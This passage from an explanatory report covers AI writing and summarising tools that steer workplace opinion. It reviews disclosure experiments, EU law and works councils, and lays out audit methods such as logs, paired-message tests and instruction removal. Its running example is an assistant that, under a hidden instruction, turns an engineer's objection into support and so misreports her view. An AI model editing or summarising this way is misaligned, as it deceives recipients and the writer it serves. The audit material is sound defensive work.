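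| What the note discloses | What the committee would read | Have experiments tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | "Edited with AI" | Many times |
| Changes | "The AI replaced 'I don't think we should commit to March' with 'Happy to support the March launch!'" | Only in part |
| Aim | "The AI has instructions to keep messages positive and solution-oriented" | A few times, with chatbots |
| Who set the aim | "The head of product wrote these instructions" | Apparently never |

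Researchers have tested the note "Edited with AI" more than any other, and it is the one that European law comes closest to requiring. But it would not have told the committee that the engineer opposed March.

### Labels and persuasion

Simply labeling a message as AI-written does little to make it less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average, the messages shifted support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The average shift differed by only 0.11 points between readers who saw the AI label and those who saw no label, and the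 95% interval excludes a difference of more than about two points.

Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain this. The label's wording might explain it, since the flattering description "expert AI model" could have offset any suspicion. The researchers also chose policies on which few people have firm views.

Some older findings seem to conflict with those of Gallegos and colleagues. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. But people can call an argument weak and still change their minds, and Gallegos and colleagues measured how much people's views changed.

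Labels have more effect on pictures than on written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels reduced belief in the claims implied by AI-generated images by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense because a photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera took it, while an argument about drug imports is equally good whoever wrote it. The engineer's email contains statements of both kinds. Her delivery figures would be true whoever typed them, but "happy to support the March launch" is evidence of her opinion only if the words are hers.

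### Disclosing the aim

The best test of a more specific disclosure is in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), in which 1,500 UK adults chatted with an OpenAI model that argued for one of 60 policies. Everyone got the same chatbot, but the disclosures differed. A third of participants saw none, and another third saw a card and a permanent banner identifying the chatbot as AI. The last third saw the same card, expanded to include the position the chatbot would argue for, its actual instructions, and the fact that these told it to hide its goal.

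The chatbot moved attitudes by 12.6 points without a disclosure, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 when people also knew its aim. The label probably failed because it added no new information. In every group, 98% or 99% of people knew they had been talking to an AI, and 29.5% of the group without a label wrongly remembered seeing one. Email recipients, by contrast, often can't tell whether AI wrote a message. But labels also made no difference in the study by Gallegos and colleagues, where only 31% of the people who saw no label thought AI had written their message.

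People who knew the chatbot's aim looked harder for flaws in its arguments, felt more manipulated and rated it about five points colder, though they didn't get significantly angrier. The disclosure reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect to half of what it was among people who didn't know the aim.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of the card worked. Learning that a chatbot has been instructed to conceal its goal is alarming, and most office assistants presumably have no such instructions. Participants also had to keep the card on screen for at least ten seconds, and they had only one conversation. An employee who saw the same note under every email would probably stop reading it.

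Disclosure worked less well in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues. They warned one group that the chatbot would promote some of the books, and marked those books "Sponsored". In this group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who got no warning. About 20% would have done so by chance, so the disclosure removed only about 14% of the chatbot's effect. Given the standard errors, the true change in the share choosing a sponsored book could be anything from a drop of about 12 percentage points to a rise of one.

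When the researchers later explained the whole experiment, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about five percentage points. It fell just as much among those who had seen the labels, which suggests that they had not taken them in. Shoppers are used to ignoring the word "Sponsored", and someone who wants an enjoyable novel has little reason to resist a suggestion.

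Vague warnings to writers have also failed, both in the 2026 experiments with slanted suggestions and when Röttger and colleagues showed people pop-ups about AI editing. The card that worked stated the exact position the chatbot would defend. No experiment has compared a vague warning with a specific one on the same task, but an employer who has to choose between them should say which way the AI leans.

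Disclosing the aim reveals only what somebody wrote down, so a disclosure can't reveal a bias that came from training, however well it is worded. Even a published instruction can have effects that readers don't foresee, as X's guideline for Grok did.

The chatbot experiment also doesn't show whether it matters who set the aim, because all three groups knew they were hearing from a campaign that supported the policy. An office committee could react very differently to "the vendor gives every customer this instruction" than to "your head of product added this instruction last week", but no one seems to have tested this.

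### Showing what changed

Showing recipients what the AI changed would expose a bias whether or not anyone had intended it. No published experiment appears to have shown recipients a sender's original message beside the AI's version. The closest is *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2025), in which 261 Japanese participants read texts such as apology letters and equipment tutorials and rated the author. They rated the author again after seeing highlights on the sentences that AI had supposedly written or edited.

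The more text the researchers attributed to AI, the less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable the author seemed. Trust, caring and likability fell furthest for personal messages such as letters to friends. People who knew more about AI were more tolerant.

GPT-4o had actually written all the texts, and software had picked the highlighted sentences at random. One participant thought the AI's editing had made the sentences shorter, and many complained of mechanical or unnatural wording. Readers had no original to compare, so they guessed at what had changed. A highlight on "Happy to support the March launch!" would have shown the committee that AI had changed the sentence, but not that the sentence had replaced an objection.

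More detailed disclosure can also make readers check sources more often. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, had 40 people read news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a paragraph on what the AI had done at each stage of production. Only the paragraph reduced trust. Participants looked up an article's source more often with either disclosure than with none, and most often with the detailed one. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a loss of trust isn't always bad, since a committee that trusted its summaries less and opened the threads more often would be better informed.

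Many writers would object to sending their drafts along with the finished text. The warehouse manager used the tool partly so that nobody would read "I might be missing something". A less intrusive option would be to show the comparison only to her before she sends the message, with any changed claim or recommendation marked. This would help only if she read it, and it would not help with summaries, which the people who wrote the messages seldom see.

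### The price of admitting to AI use

Disclosing AI use can harm the sender even when it does little to protect the reader. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how disclosure affects trust. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* gives some of the results: students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he or she used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their ads disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it. Trust also fell among people who often used AI themselves, and it fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

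In a later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann trace the loss of trust to three impressions: that the person isn't working in the normal way, is less committed to the job, and is being less authentic.

The most relevant evidence on office email comes from Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman, who surveyed 1,158 full-time US professionals. As Dolan (2025), in *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*, explains, each person considered an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals. It came either from the participant or from a supervisor, and the researchers varied how much of it AI had written. The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* gives the figures for sincerity and professionalism, and Dolan gives those for authorship:

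| Share who agreed that the supervisor | Light AI use | Heavy AI use |
|---|---|---|
| was sincere | 83% | 40–52% |
| sent a professional message | 95% | 69–73% |
| was the author | 93% | 25% |

The 25% figure is for people who did not see the prompt the supervisor typed. Others saw it, which is the closest this research comes to showing recipients the sender's own words.

Participants judged their own use of AI much more leniently than a supervisor's. Congratulatory messages also depend on sincerity more than most work messages do, so AI use might do less harm in a report on late deliveries. The University of Florida also says that employees can often detect AI-written text, but the survey can't show this, because the researchers told participants how much AI the sender had used.

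The penalty depends on the kind of message, and doesn't reflect a general dislike of people who use AI. In two studies with 399 people, reported in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) added an AI label to kind messages, such as apologies, and to unkind ones, such as blame. The label made people who sent thanks or apologies seem less warm, but not people who bragged or blamed. They conclude that readers treat an AI-assisted message as weaker evidence of the sender's character, good or bad. If that extends to opinions, a label could make even an accurately edited objection look less firmly held.

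### Why senders and operators keep quiet

If admitting to AI use lowers trust, people have a reason to hide it. But the University of Arizona researchers found that trust falls even further when someone else reveals it. Suppose, for illustration, that a writer loses 18 points of trust by admitting to AI use and 30 by being exposed. Silence then reduces trust less on average, unless the chance of exposure is above 60%. A colleague can seldom prove that a three-sentence email came from a rewriting tool.

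Workers' reports fit this reasoning. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, 39% disclosed AI use only if a client asked, and 7% did not disclose it at all. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) cites research in which people's reports of their own AI use were up to 40% lower than their reports of other people's. Some of that gap could come from people overestimating how much others use AI.

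Mandatory disclosure doesn't necessarily stop people from hiding their use of AI. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models a platform that requires creators to declare AI use and penalises those it catches hiding it. As AI content becomes more valuable, the platform chooses a moderate penalty because a harsh one would drive away content it wants to keep. Under the moderate penalty, some creators still hide their AI use.

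An employer could have the mail program label every message it edits. Staff would no longer choose whether to disclose, although they could avoid the label by pasting in text from another chatbot. The penalty for disclosure would also be spread evenly, but readers would learn almost nothing from a label that appeared on nearly every message.

Operators have a similar incentive to hide an assistant's aim. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants saw the chatbot's instructions, they found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A manager who had slanted an assistant towards the March launch would be unlikely to disclose this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that an operator can misreport its purpose, so they want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

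### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law on the subject. It places duties on providers, which develop AI systems, and on deployers, which use them. An employer that gives its staff a rewriting tool is usually a deployer. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed some of the duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In December 2026 the position of an ordinary email-rewriting tool is roughly this:

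| Rule | Applies from | Does it cover the tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5: ban on manipulative techniques | 2 February 2025 | Almost certainly not |
| Article 50(1): telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Towards the writer, unless it is obvious; not towards the recipient |
| Article 50(2): machine-readable marks on AI output | 2 August 2026, with a few extra months for older systems | Only if it does more than standard editing |
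| Article 50(4): visible labels on published text | 2 August 2026 | Not for internal email |
| Article 26(7): telling workers about high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Not unless it also assesses staff or has another high-risk use |

Article 5 bans a system only if it meets all of these conditions. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Those techniques must seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A tool that softens objections because of an accident of training probably does not meet the first condition.

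A hidden instruction to weaken every objection to a March launch comes much closer, since it is deceptive and could change the committee's decision. But a failed launch mainly costs the company money, and a court might not consider that significant harm to anyone. The case would be stronger if the product were a medical device and one of the objections concerned a safety fault.

The transparency duty in the first paragraph of Article 50 protects people who interact directly with an AI system. The engineer does so when she clicks the rewrite button, but she already knows it is AI. The committee members are corresponding with the engineer, so the law doesn't require anyone to tell them about the tool. An AI meeting facilitator that answers questions in the chat must be recognisable as AI.

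The second paragraph requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. It exempts tools with "an assistive function for standard editing" and those that don't substantially alter the input or its meaning. The exemption would cover correcting the engineer's spelling but arguably not turning her objection into support, so whether the duty applies depends on a change that nobody has noticed. Even then, the mark would not help her readers much, because it needn't be visible and contains no record of the original.

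The fourth paragraph does require a visible disclosure, but only for text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, so it does not cover an internal email about a launch date. Even for published text of this kind, the deployer is exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

**Article 26** requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, decisions about promotion or dismissal, and monitoring or evaluating employees' performance. The requirement was due to start in August 2026, but the Omnibus delayed it to December 2027 for the uses on this list and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

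Rewriting email is not on the list. The Act's preamble even says that a listed use carries less risk when, for example, the AI only improves the professional tone of a finished draft. This assumes that changing the tone doesn't change the message, but the comparisons of texts before and after editing give good reason to doubt that. A meeting assistant that scored employees on their contributions would be treated differently, because it would be evaluating them.

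### The gap in EU law

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* argues that adding a bias to people's messages is "problematic" but legal in the EU. Its analysis is about online platforms. General-purpose model providers must document how they tested their models, but it is unclear whether they must test for a tendency to push opinions in one direction, or disclose such a tendency. Providers of the largest models must also reduce systemic risks. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that biased editing would count as a systemic risk, because a biased text need not be illegal, false or discriminatory.

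They find the same weakness in the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce risks, including those to civic debate and elections. They also doubt that the EU would enforce its rules firmly against big American technology companies.

The paper's description of the AI Act as "not yet in force" is out of date. The Act entered into force in 2024, and Article 50 has applied since August 2026. The criticism of the law still holds, because Article 50 contains so little about edited text. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that a general duty to label AI content might make readers more critical, but note that this needs more research. The label experiments give little reason to expect a large effect.

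The gap is wider inside a company, because the Digital Services Act's platform duties apply to services that spread information to the public and so don't cover internal email. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose the EU's rules on political advertising as a better model, because these require advertisers to name the sponsor. An equivalent rule for office assistants would reveal who had set the assistant's aim, but none exists.

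### Works councils

Employees in some countries have stronger rights through works councils, the elected bodies that represent staff within a firm. In Germany, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long applied this rule to any technology capable of such monitoring. A rewriting tool that records who used it and when would normally need the council's agreement, even if the vendor had turned the tool on by default. Employers must also inform the council in good time when they plan to use AI, and the council can bring in an expert to assess it.

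These rights can have real force. The works councils in Wenker's smart-reply experiment blocked questions that touched on personal performance. France requires employers to consult staff representatives about new technology. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre ordered a company that had already begun a pilot to suspend several AI tools until it had finished the consultation.

The German right to refuse a tool, however, depends on whether the employer can use it to monitor staff. In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court ruled that an employer could allow ChatGPT without the works council's agreement, because staff used their own accounts in a browser and the employer couldn't see what they did there. By the same logic, a council might be unable to veto a tool that slanted every message but gave the employer no data about individuals. A council that has a veto can use it to negotiate, for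 instance by agreeing to a tool only if the council can read the system prompt.

The same right affects any attempt to investigate steering. A record of the engineer's draft would show her employer what she had typed before she changed her mind. In a German firm with a works council, the employer would need the council's agreement before keeping such records.

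## Logs and audits that could detect steering

If the March launch goes badly, the company may ask why the committee never saw the engineer's objection. To reconstruct what happened between her first draft and the message her colleagues read, it will need a record that some program kept at the time.

### What a log has to contain

Seven items matter most. Without each of them, some question about the email would have no answer:

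| Missing item | What nobody could establish later |
|---|---|
| The writer's original text | Whether the assistant changed her position at all |
| Every suggestion it offered | Whether it pushed one way, including in suggestions she refused |
| What she accepted | Whether the final wording came from her or from the assistant |
| The text her colleagues received | Whether a later edit or summary changed the message again |
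| The model version | Whether the shift began with a software update |
| The system prompt | Whether an instruction caused the shift or the model did so unprompted |
| Who changed the system prompt, and when | Whether anyone did it on purpose, and whom to ask |

The log also needs to include the writer's request. Unless investigators know that the engineer asked for a more constructive tone, they can't separate the change she wanted from the change the assistant added. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) proposes storing each request with its intent, the passage it concerns, and snapshots of the text before and after. Asking people afterwards is a poor substitute. In research the paper cites, people misremembered whether text was theirs or the AI's, especially when both had worked on it.

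Laban, Vig and colleagues at the software company Salesforce built a working example, an editor called InkSync, which they describe in *Beyond the Chat* (2023). InkSync represents each suggestion as the original words, the proposed replacement and a flag for any new information. The writer accepts or dismisses the suggestion, and an auditor can later trace all the AI's text that remains in the document. In a test with outreach emails, InkSync's checks during editing led people to accept 44% fewer inaccurate edits. The later audit helped find up to 73% of inaccurate edits.

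InkSync looks for false information that the AI added, but an AI can also steer by deleting information. If a rewrite dropped "we have no second source", InkSync would not flag the change. A tool for detecting steering would also have to flag removed claims and recommendations.

Recording which suggestions a writer accepts is easy when the writer has to press a key or button to adopt them, as *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) recommends. It is harder when people work with a separate chatbot, because the office program receives only the pasted text. Of 64 US professionals whom Laban and colleagues surveyed, 17% said they copied the chatbot's new version whole, and most said they merged parts of it by hand.

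*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends a ledger that records every change to the system prompt, with its time, its author and any approval, and that reveals later tampering. In one of the paper's invented cases, which resembles the launch, a hospital assistant drafts doctors' notes, and some patients' follow-up tests come late. To find out whether the assistant left out recommendations, investigators need to know which prompt it was using at the time and how often doctors accepted its drafts almost unchanged.

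### What workplace products record

Microsoft's Copilot leaves a fuller record than Gemini in Gmail or Slack's summaries, but it is spread across several places. Microsoft's audit log records who used Copilot, when and in which program, which files or emails it read, and the model's name and version. It has a separate code for Copilot working in Outlook's compose window. The log identifies prompts and responses only by number. Their text is stored in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, which investigators can search with eDiscovery tools (software for finding records in legal cases), as the Microsoft employee davidrobbins explains in *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (2026).

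According to Microsoft, the stored prompts include text that users type and ready-made prompts they select. This description doesn't make clear whether clicking a rewrite button also stores the draft, but a firm could find out by rewriting a test message and searching for the original. The common audit fields don't contain the system prompt or show whether the user accepted a response.

When a firm builds its own agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft logs which user changed a component and what changed. That could identify a department head who had added a line about March. But administrators can set the retention period for the agent's conversations to zero days. The log would then record that a conversation took place, but not what the agent wrote.

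Retention policies and legal holds don't cover Copilot's memories, davidrobbins writes, so a user who deletes a recommendation that a website planted there may also delete the evidence.

Google's log records the specific kind of help but none of the text. The actions in Google's *Gemini in Workspace Apps Activity Events* include "refine_persuasive", "refine_friendly" and "formalize", so a firm could count how often staff asked for more persuasive wording in the week before a vote. Each event also records the program and the part of the interface, but not the model version or whether the writer accepted the result. The history goes back 180 days. The administrator's view, in Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events*, adds details such as the person, the time and the device.

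In June 2026, Google (2026) let firms set retention rules for conversations in the separate Gemini app. The rules exclude "Help me write" in Gmail and Docs, the feature that would handle an email like the engineer's. Other Google products can keep fuller records. TechRadar's *Watch out* reports that Gemini's side panel now keeps a private history of each user's chats, and IT Brief UK reports that administrators can set Gemini Enterprise to log complete prompts and responses.

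Slack does not store the conversation summaries that readers request, which disappear when the reader closes them. It does keep recaps for 90 days, and it treats summaries that an automated workflow posts to a channel like any other message. Slack's engineers say they follow a principle of "least data", and that only the person who requests a summary sees it. This is good for privacy, but if a committee member voted after reading "Team supports March launch", nobody could later retrieve that sentence, and running the summariser again might produce a different one. Anthropic's Claude, which firms can add to Slack, does keep transcripts, so records can differ greatly between AI tools in the same workspace.

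None of this documentation describes a record that links a draft to the AI's suggestion, the writer's choice, the sent message and the system prompt in use at the time. An investigator would have to link these by hand, and some of the links would be missing in Gmail or Slack.

### Testing the assistant with paired messages

An auditor can do without old records by creating new evidence. A paired audit of the rewriting tool could go like this:

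1. Write pairs of messages about one proposal, one for it and one against it, with the same length, tone and amount of evidence. The partner of the engineer's email might be, "I think we should commit to March. The supplier met its last three deliveries and we have a second source."
2. Send each message through the assistant that staff use, with the same request and in a new session. Repeat this several times, because the output varies.
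3. Have people or software score every original and every rewrite from 0 (completely against March) to 1 (completely for it), without knowing which is which.
4. Subtract each original's score from its rewrite's score, then average the two shifts in each pair.
5. Average the results of all the pairs and test whether the answer differs from zero.

If the assistant makes both messages more emphatic, the supporting one might move by +0.05 and the objection by −0.05, for an average of zero. If it leaves the supporting message alone and softens the objection by 0.06, the average is +0.03, a push towards March.

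How many pairs this takes depends on how much their results vary. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.15 and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of 0.03 with the usual two-sided 5% test. The number of pairs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 / 0.03)² = 7.84 × 25 = 196

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Parisi and colleagues used the same kind of formula to plan their charity experiment. The 0.15 is an assumption, but a pilot with about 30 pairs could provide a measured value. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many pairs, or 784.

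Extra outputs from the same message don't count as extra pairs. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* used three wordings of the request and five outputs per wording, and treated the resulting 15 rewrites of each text as repeated measurements of that text. An auditor who ran 20 pairs 15 times and counted 300 pairs would be far too confident in the result.

Research on discrimination by AI has long used paired tests. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), for example, uses matched prompts to compare the advice that models give to people with different identities. An employer could similarly test the same objection with only the sender's job title changed, to see whether the assistant softens it more when the sender is junior than when the sender is a director.

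### Opposite shifts and selective edits

A single average can hide serious steering. If the assistant shifts messages about launch dates by +0.06 and messages about outsourcing by −0.06, an audit that mixes the two topics equally will measure an average shift of zero. Opposite shifts like these are realistic, because the model Gemma pushed tweets towards "in favour" on most topics but against atheism. The average can never reveal steering in budgets, because the shares must add up to 100% and so the average change across all the projects is zero however much money the assistant moves between them.

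The auditor therefore needs enough pairs to get a separate result for each topic. Testing six topics at the 5% level gives six chances of a false alarm. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by six, which raises the requirement from 196 to about 303 pairs per topic, or roughly 1,800 altogether. Software can process that many messages quickly, but writing well-matched pairs would take people weeks. A firm would do better to start with the two or three kinds of decision that matter most to it.

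An assistant with an objective might edit only the messages that could affect a vote. An audit could miss this steering if its test messages are about an invented project, with no thread around them and no decision pending. The auditor should put some of the test pairs in realistic threads, with a named committee and a deadline, and compare results with and without that context.

### Removing one instruction at a time

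Once a paired audit finds a shift, the auditor looks for its cause. The auditor runs the test messages with the complete system prompt, then runs them again with one line deleted, and repeats this for each line, restoring the previous one first. If the shift shrinks when a line is deleted, that line is a cause. Researchers used this method to trace the slant in X's "Explain this post" feature to a single guideline.

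The procedure takes 13 runs for a system prompt of 12 lines. With 196 pairs, that is 5,096 rewrites without repeating any runs. Any shift that remains after the auditor removes all 12 lines comes from the model itself or from a part of the prompt that the auditor can't reach. An employer can usually remove its own instructions but not the vendor's.

Deleting one line at a time can miss an effect that two lines share. If the prompt contains both "keep messages positive" and "focus on solutions", deleting either one may change little because the other still softens objections. The auditor can also delete lines in pairs, of which a 12-line prompt has 66, or test each line alone in an otherwise empty prompt.

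A line that causes steering might be reworded instead of deleted. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) searched for the words in a prompt that made a model's output more right-leaning. New prompts containing those words also produced more right-leaning text, and rewording prompts without changing their meaning greatly reduced the lean. The prompts were headlines rather than standing instructions, so the method might work less well on an office assistant. Any new wording needs its own paired audit, because a sensible-sounding instruction not to distort writers' stances made little difference in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*.

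### Withholding the assistant from some groups

Neither audit measures what a committee decides. To measure that, a firm needs a holdout, in which it randomly chooses some groups to work without the assistant for a few months and compares their decisions with everyone else's. The firm should randomise whole teams, because individuals without the tool would still read their colleagues' AI-edited messages.

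Suppose the decision is what share of a budget goes to one type of project. The largest shift in the charity experiment was 5.5 percentage points. If groups typically differ from one another by 20 points (the standard deviation), the number of groups needed with the assistant, and again without it, is

n = 2 × 7.84 × (20 / 5.5)² ≈ 208

The 2 is there because chance affects the averages of both sets of groups. The firm would need 416 groups making comparable decisions, and few firms have that many. With 40 teams, 20 on each side, it could reliably detect only a shift of about 18 points. Steering could move $100,000 of a $1 million budget without the holdout detecting it.

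A firm needs fewer teams if each team makes one decision with the assistant and one without, in random order. If a team's two decisions correlate at 0.5, about 104 teams are enough. But the two decisions have to be similar, and habits that a team picked up from the assistant may persist after the firm switches it off.

A difference in decisions would also be hard to interpret. Teams without summaries might read more of each thread, or run out of time, and either could change a budget even if the summaries weren't slanted. The assistant might also have improved the decisions by bringing out facts that people would have missed.

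Messages are much easier to audit than decisions. An auditor can write 200 more test pairs in a few days and run the same message through two versions of a prompt, but a committee can't make the same decision twice without remembering the first time. Employers can reasonably limit how far an assistant may shift messages, and act when it exceeds those limits, without waiting for proof that decisions changed. The weakness of such limits is that nobody knows how far wording can shift before a real committee's decisions change.

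A simpler holdout can measure what readers learn from a summary rather than what they decide. The firm could randomly give half of a group of readers the AI summary of an old thread and the other half the full thread, then ask both groups whether anyone opposed the launch and why. If many more of the thread's readers can name the supplier problem, the summary omits it or makes it easy to miss.

### Comparing summaries with their sources

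A stance score is a poor test of a summary, because a summary can leave out the decisive fact and still sound balanced. Measures of overall similarity aren't enough either. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier work that found summarisers can suppress minority views even when their summaries stay close in meaning to the source.

A check for steering in a summary has to start from the original thread. Someone who hasn't seen the summary lists every distinct point in the thread, who made it, which side it supports and whether anyone else made it too. A second person then compares the list with the summary and marks each point as present, weakened, missing or credited to the wrong colleague.

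A single thread provides little evidence of steering, so an auditor needs to examine many. If a summariser keeps 90% of supporting points and 70% of objections, about 60 points of each kind would be enough to detect the difference, provided the points were independent. Points from the same thread are not independent, so the auditor should plan to collect more.

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* cites a standard under which summaries should represent speakers equally accurately whatever their party, language or place in the speaking order. In a firm, the auditor could use the same list to compare how accurately summaries represent senior and junior staff, fluent and less fluent writers, and early and late messages. In long threads, where asking everybody is impractical, the auditor could look for minority views with software that picks out unusual opinions, as *Can AI Truly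 Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* did.

The auditor should also test a reversed thread, in which the shared facts count against a March launch and the facts that only one person knows count in favour of it. A summariser that just keeps shared facts will now make the launch look worse, while one that favours March will still keep the arguments for it.

### Readable rules and the sender's approval

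A chat transcript shows what a facilitator posted, but not when it chose to stay silent. Liu and colleagues' self-taught facilitator records both, along with its reasons and the rules it relied on. An auditor could compare how often it questioned an early consensus for March with how often it questioned one against March. If a rule seemed responsible for a difference, the auditor could test this by deleting the rule and replaying the same conversations.

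When an AI relays what someone told it privately, the obvious safeguard is to ask that person first. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (Cheng, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a chat assistant called Spritz with 12 students in Taiwan. When Spritz detected a disagreement, it paused the group chat, questioned the members privately and posted an anonymous synthesis. The researchers conclude that members should be able to review, revise or withhold the AI's version of their views before the group sees it. Spritz had no such step, so they have not tested this proposal.

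Asking people to approve the AI's version of their views would have given the engineer a chance to restore her objection in the committee's summary. The firm could also record how often people reject that version. If people who oppose March reject it twice as often as people who support March, the firm has a reason to investigate, even if it stores none of the text.

But writers may approve changes too readily. Some of the students liked Spritz because it softened disagreements, and one called it "a lubricant for team emotions". Showing writers more information doesn't necessarily help. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 researchers used a tool that compared each claim in an AI's answer with the evidence in its sources. They trusted the AI less than they did when it gave ordinary citations, but edited its text about as much, partly because they were short of time and the tool was slow and complicated.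 An approval screen should therefore show one or two changes that matter, such as "Your recommendation to wait is no longer in this message."

Asking each sender to approve their part of the summary also can't reveal a slant in how the AI combines the senders' views. The engineer and the warehouse manager could both approve accurate sentences about their own problems, and the AI could then place those sentences below three paragraphs on the trade fair.

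| Design | What it can detect | Cost | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete log | What happened to a particular message, and who changed the instructions | Little storage, but a serious loss of privacy | Vendor, employer and staff |
| Paired messages | An average push in rewriting on the topics tested | About 196 pairs per topic for a shift of 0.03 | Anyone with an account |
| Instruction removal | Which instruction causes a push | One full run per line | Whoever controls the system prompt |
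| Group holdout | A change in decisions, whatever its cause | About 416 groups for a 5.5-point shift | Management and many teams |
| Summary against source | Missing, weakened or misattributed points | Two people's reading time for each thread | Whoever holds the threads and summaries |
| Sender approval | Changes that writers notice in their own points | Some seconds per message | Vendor and writers |

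### Surveillance

A manager could search a complete log to find out who had privately opposed the launch. People who knew this might stop typing honest drafts into the assistant, or use a chatbot on their own phones, and the log would then miss the messages most worth checking.

Microsoft stores users' Copilot prompts in a hidden folder that compliance administrators can search but users can't open directly. *The HaLLMark Effect* (2023) describes the opposite approach, a record of AI help that writers use to check their own compliance with writing policies and decide what to disclose. The tool's designers say it is not meant for enforcement. If the engineer held such a record, she could show her draft to anyone who asked why she had supported March. But the firm couldn't search everyone's drafts for patterns unless they agreed to share them.

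This objection applies mainly to keeping all drafts. Paired messages and instruction removal use invented text, so they require no surveillance. A firm could run those tests first. It could also keep a permanent history of model versions and system prompts, which contains no information about individual employees, and ask volunteers for a small sample of real drafts. It could delete the sample after scoring, but then nobody could recheck the scores.

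### Who runs the audit

An operator that audits itself chooses the topics, the test messages and what counts as an acceptable shift, and it can withhold the result. If the head of product wrote the steering instruction, the product department is a poor choice of auditor. The tamper-evident ledger that Ojewale and colleagues propose would stop an operator from rewriting the history of its system prompt unnoticed, but it can't guarantee that the operator recorded every change.

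The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to undergo independent audits and give vetted researchers access to data. These duties don't apply inside a firm, but a works council or an outside auditor could write test messages and keep them secret until the test is over, so that nobody could adjust the assistant to pass. The vendor would have to confirm that the test account used the same model and instructions as every other account.

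If company rules allow it, employees can also do a small audit without permission from anyone who runs the assistant. With 20 pairs and the same assumptions as before, they could detect a shift of about 0.09. An audit of this size is too coarse to detect a slight tilt, but it is enough to expose an instruction that heavily softens most objections.

### Biased scorers

Stance scores contain errors, and comparing a message's scores before and after the assistant's changes doesn't necessarily cancel them. Software that scores politeness as agreement will rate a friendlier objection as partial support, so an assistant that changed only the tone would appear to push towards March. Scorers can also fail on a different kind of text. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that the classifiers they had built for tweets were inadequate for Grok's claims, many of which were neutral, as work messages often are.

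The auditor can test for the politeness error by giving the scorer friendly and unfriendly messages that people wrote to express the same position. The scores should match. Using a scorer from a different developer than the assistant's also helps, although models from different developers often share biases. So does having people from both sides of the question score a random sample blind. Liu and colleagues compared their AI judge with human annotators and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good agreement, but errors could still exceed a shift of 0.03 if they all go in one direction.

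Finally, the auditor can check that the audit works by adding a known bias to a test copy of the system prompt. Adding "favour the March launch" should shift the scores clearly, and a milder line such as "keep the team moving towards its dates" should shift them less. If the audit misses both, its failure to find bias in the real assistant is very little evidence that the assistant is unbiased.
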